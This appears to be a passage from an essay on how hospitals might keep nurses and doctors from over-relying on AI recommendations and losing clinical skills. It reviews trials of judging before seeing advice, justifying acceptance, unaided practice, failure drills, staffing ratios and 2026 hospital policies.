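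In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied 199 people who made decisions about nutrition with suggestions from an AI. Designs that forced people to think, including one that made them decide before they saw the suggestion, reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with designs that only explained the suggestion. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so nurses may look for ways around them.

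The nurse could make her own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation in one case in five, chosen at random, which would take her a minute an hour. The hospital could instead select the doubtful recommendations, using warnings like the traffic light that raised doctors' scores in the second Pakistani trial. But she would then accept any error the warnings missed, so it seems wise to keep some random checks.

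Judging first would also let a hospital measure awareness on a real ward, an advantage I think is underrated. If a nurse records which patient she thinks is getting worse before the software shows its ranking, the hospital can later compare her answer with what happened. Acceptance rates can't measure awareness. In healthcare, the practice seems to have been tested only on imaging and written cases, not with nurses on a ward.

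### Giving a reason for accepting

Hospital software often requires clinicians to give a reason for overriding a warning but not for following it, so following it is the quickest way to clear the screen. Hospitals could also require a reason for accepting important recommendations.

The nearest good test is a randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2016), by Meeker, Linder and colleagues, which covered 248 clinicians in 47 American primary care practices. In some practices, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that didn't warrant one had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Such prescriptions fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in those practices over 18 months. They also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any intervention, so the justification accounts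 for about 7 percentage points of the drop.

Those clinicians were justifying a departure from guidelines. A meaningless reason is easier to write when agreeing with a machine, as the nurse would be, and after a hundred recommendations she would probably type "agree" or paste the software's own explanation. The requirement might work better if it applied only to a few risky decisions and the reason had to include something she had observed herself. Before giving the restless man in bed 6 more morphine, for example, she would have to record how his belly felt. This version appears to be untested in healthcare.

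### Planned sessions without AI

Regular work without software should keep a skill in use. Doctors in both the Polish and Japanese studies still did some examinations without AI, but their unaided detection fell in Poland and did not fall in Japan. Those examinations weren't designed as practice, so neither study is a proper test. Still, the Polish result suggests that switching the software off now and then may not be enough to preserve the skill.

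Doctors also miss more adenomas when they examine patients without the software. In the American veterans' study, the adenoma detection rate was 4.9 percentage points higher when the software was available. If doctors examined 200 of every 1,000 patients without it, they would find adenomas in about ten fewer patients (200 × 0.049). Practising on recorded examinations avoids this problem and allows feedback, because somebody already knows where the adenomas are.

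Research on airline pilots may indicate which skills clinicians most need to practise. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If nurses are similar, they would gain more from practising how to tell which of eight patients is getting worse than from practising how to take a blood pressure. No randomised trial seems to have tested whether planned sessions without AI preserve a clinical skill.

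### Showing what a device compensates for

Plotting the drug dose under the blood pressure, as suggested for the bleeding patient, helps only if the nurse looks at the plot and knows what a rising dose can mean.

Continuous feedback from an automated system has helped drivers in a simulator. *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2007) tested a display for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The display continuously showed some drivers how the gap was changing and how close the system was to its limits. When the situation required harder braking than the system could provide, those drivers braked sooner and more consistently than the others, and had no collisions.

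Unlike a driver, who has only one road to watch, a nurse with eight patients may not see the display for half an hour. The drug controller trials didn't test such a display, so the simulated bleeding experiment proposed for anaesthetists would be a useful first test.

### Drills for device failure

People may check a machine more after seeing it fail than after only being told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, with 24 participants who ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. They still didn't check everything they should have, and the researchers warn that such training may not eliminate complacency.

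A ward drill could test both whether a nurse is keeping track of her patients and how well she takes over from a machine. The trainer might freeze the ranking software and ask her which patient she would see first, or stop a pump in a simulation and time how long she takes to restore the patient's blood pressure. Such drills would also provide some of the missing evidence on takeover times.

Written instructions could help clinicians take over from a machine. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga, Bader and colleagues put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated emergencies. The teams missed 6% of the vital steps when they had checklists and 23% when they didn't. But most of the emergencies were medical crises, such as severe bleeding, and a checklist is useful only once somebody has noticed that something is wrong.

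Airports run drills during normal work, using software that adds pictures of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital could likewise add an occasional false recommendation to the nurse's list and see whether she catches it. It would have to ensure that the recommendation could never be carried out, and staff might resent being tricked. But this would measure how well people catch rare errors, which the labour-ward and prescribing experiments couldn't do. Drills for failures of AI advice seem to be untested on hospital wards.

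### Fewer patients or fewer recommendations

Limits on the number of patients per nurse have the strongest evidence of benefit to patients, though the benefit has nothing to do with software. In 2016, Queensland, Australia, required an average of at least one nurse for every four patients by day and seven at night on many wards. *Effects of Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Legislation* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals covered by the rule with 28 that weren't. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with the rule and didn't change significantly in the others. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost.

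The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, and the study didn't measure how nurses used software or what they knew about their patients, so it can't show that a lighter load makes nurses check a machine more. A nurse with six patients might use the extra time to review recommendations or to wash a patient's hair. Either could help her keep track of her patients, but only the first involves checking the machine.

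A hospital can also limit the number of recommendations. Adding a fourth nurse to a ward of 24 patients leaves each nurse with six patients and about 11 recommendations an hour, which take 22 minutes to review properly instead of 30. Keeping three nurses but removing half of the recommendations cuts the review time to 15 minutes. This is much cheaper than adding a nurse, provided that someone can identify the half that matter least, but each nurse may still have too many patients to know any of them well.

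### What hospitals did in 2026

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. At the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, chief medical and information officer Sam Amirfar requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*.

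This should work against never-skilling, because a trainee can't let the software do a job she hasn't learned. It would protect against deskilling only if the hospital tested clinicians again later. The Polish endoscopists, for example, would have passed easily on their first day with the software.

Banner Health, a large American hospital group, closely reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, and its head of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Marc Benoy of Summa Health in Ohio says that nurses who don't understand how a system reaches its conclusions trust it too easily (*Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*, Becker's Hospital Review).

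Other leaders are still deciding which skills to keep. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who said at Newsweek's AI Health Summit, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Surgeon Nabil Chehade of MetroHealth used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole surgery couldn't open an abdomen, but he says newer technology now handles many of the complications that once required open surgery.

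Some writers doubt that preserving skills is the right aim. In a JAMA article described by TechTarget, they argue that AI alone will probably give better care in "cognitive medical functions" than doctors will, whether or not the doctors use AI. If so, doctors who override the software would do more harm than good on average, and practicing their skills without it would waste their time. One of the writers heads a health technology company and another is a venture capitalist, so both have an interest in this future. The prediction also concerns diagnosis and similar reasoning, and a nurse would still have to notice a patient's swollen belly before software could analyze it.

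The 2026 accounts describe policies and opinions but include no results. Brooklyn could produce some fairly easily by repeating its test of unaided skill after a year and publishing how many staff still pass.
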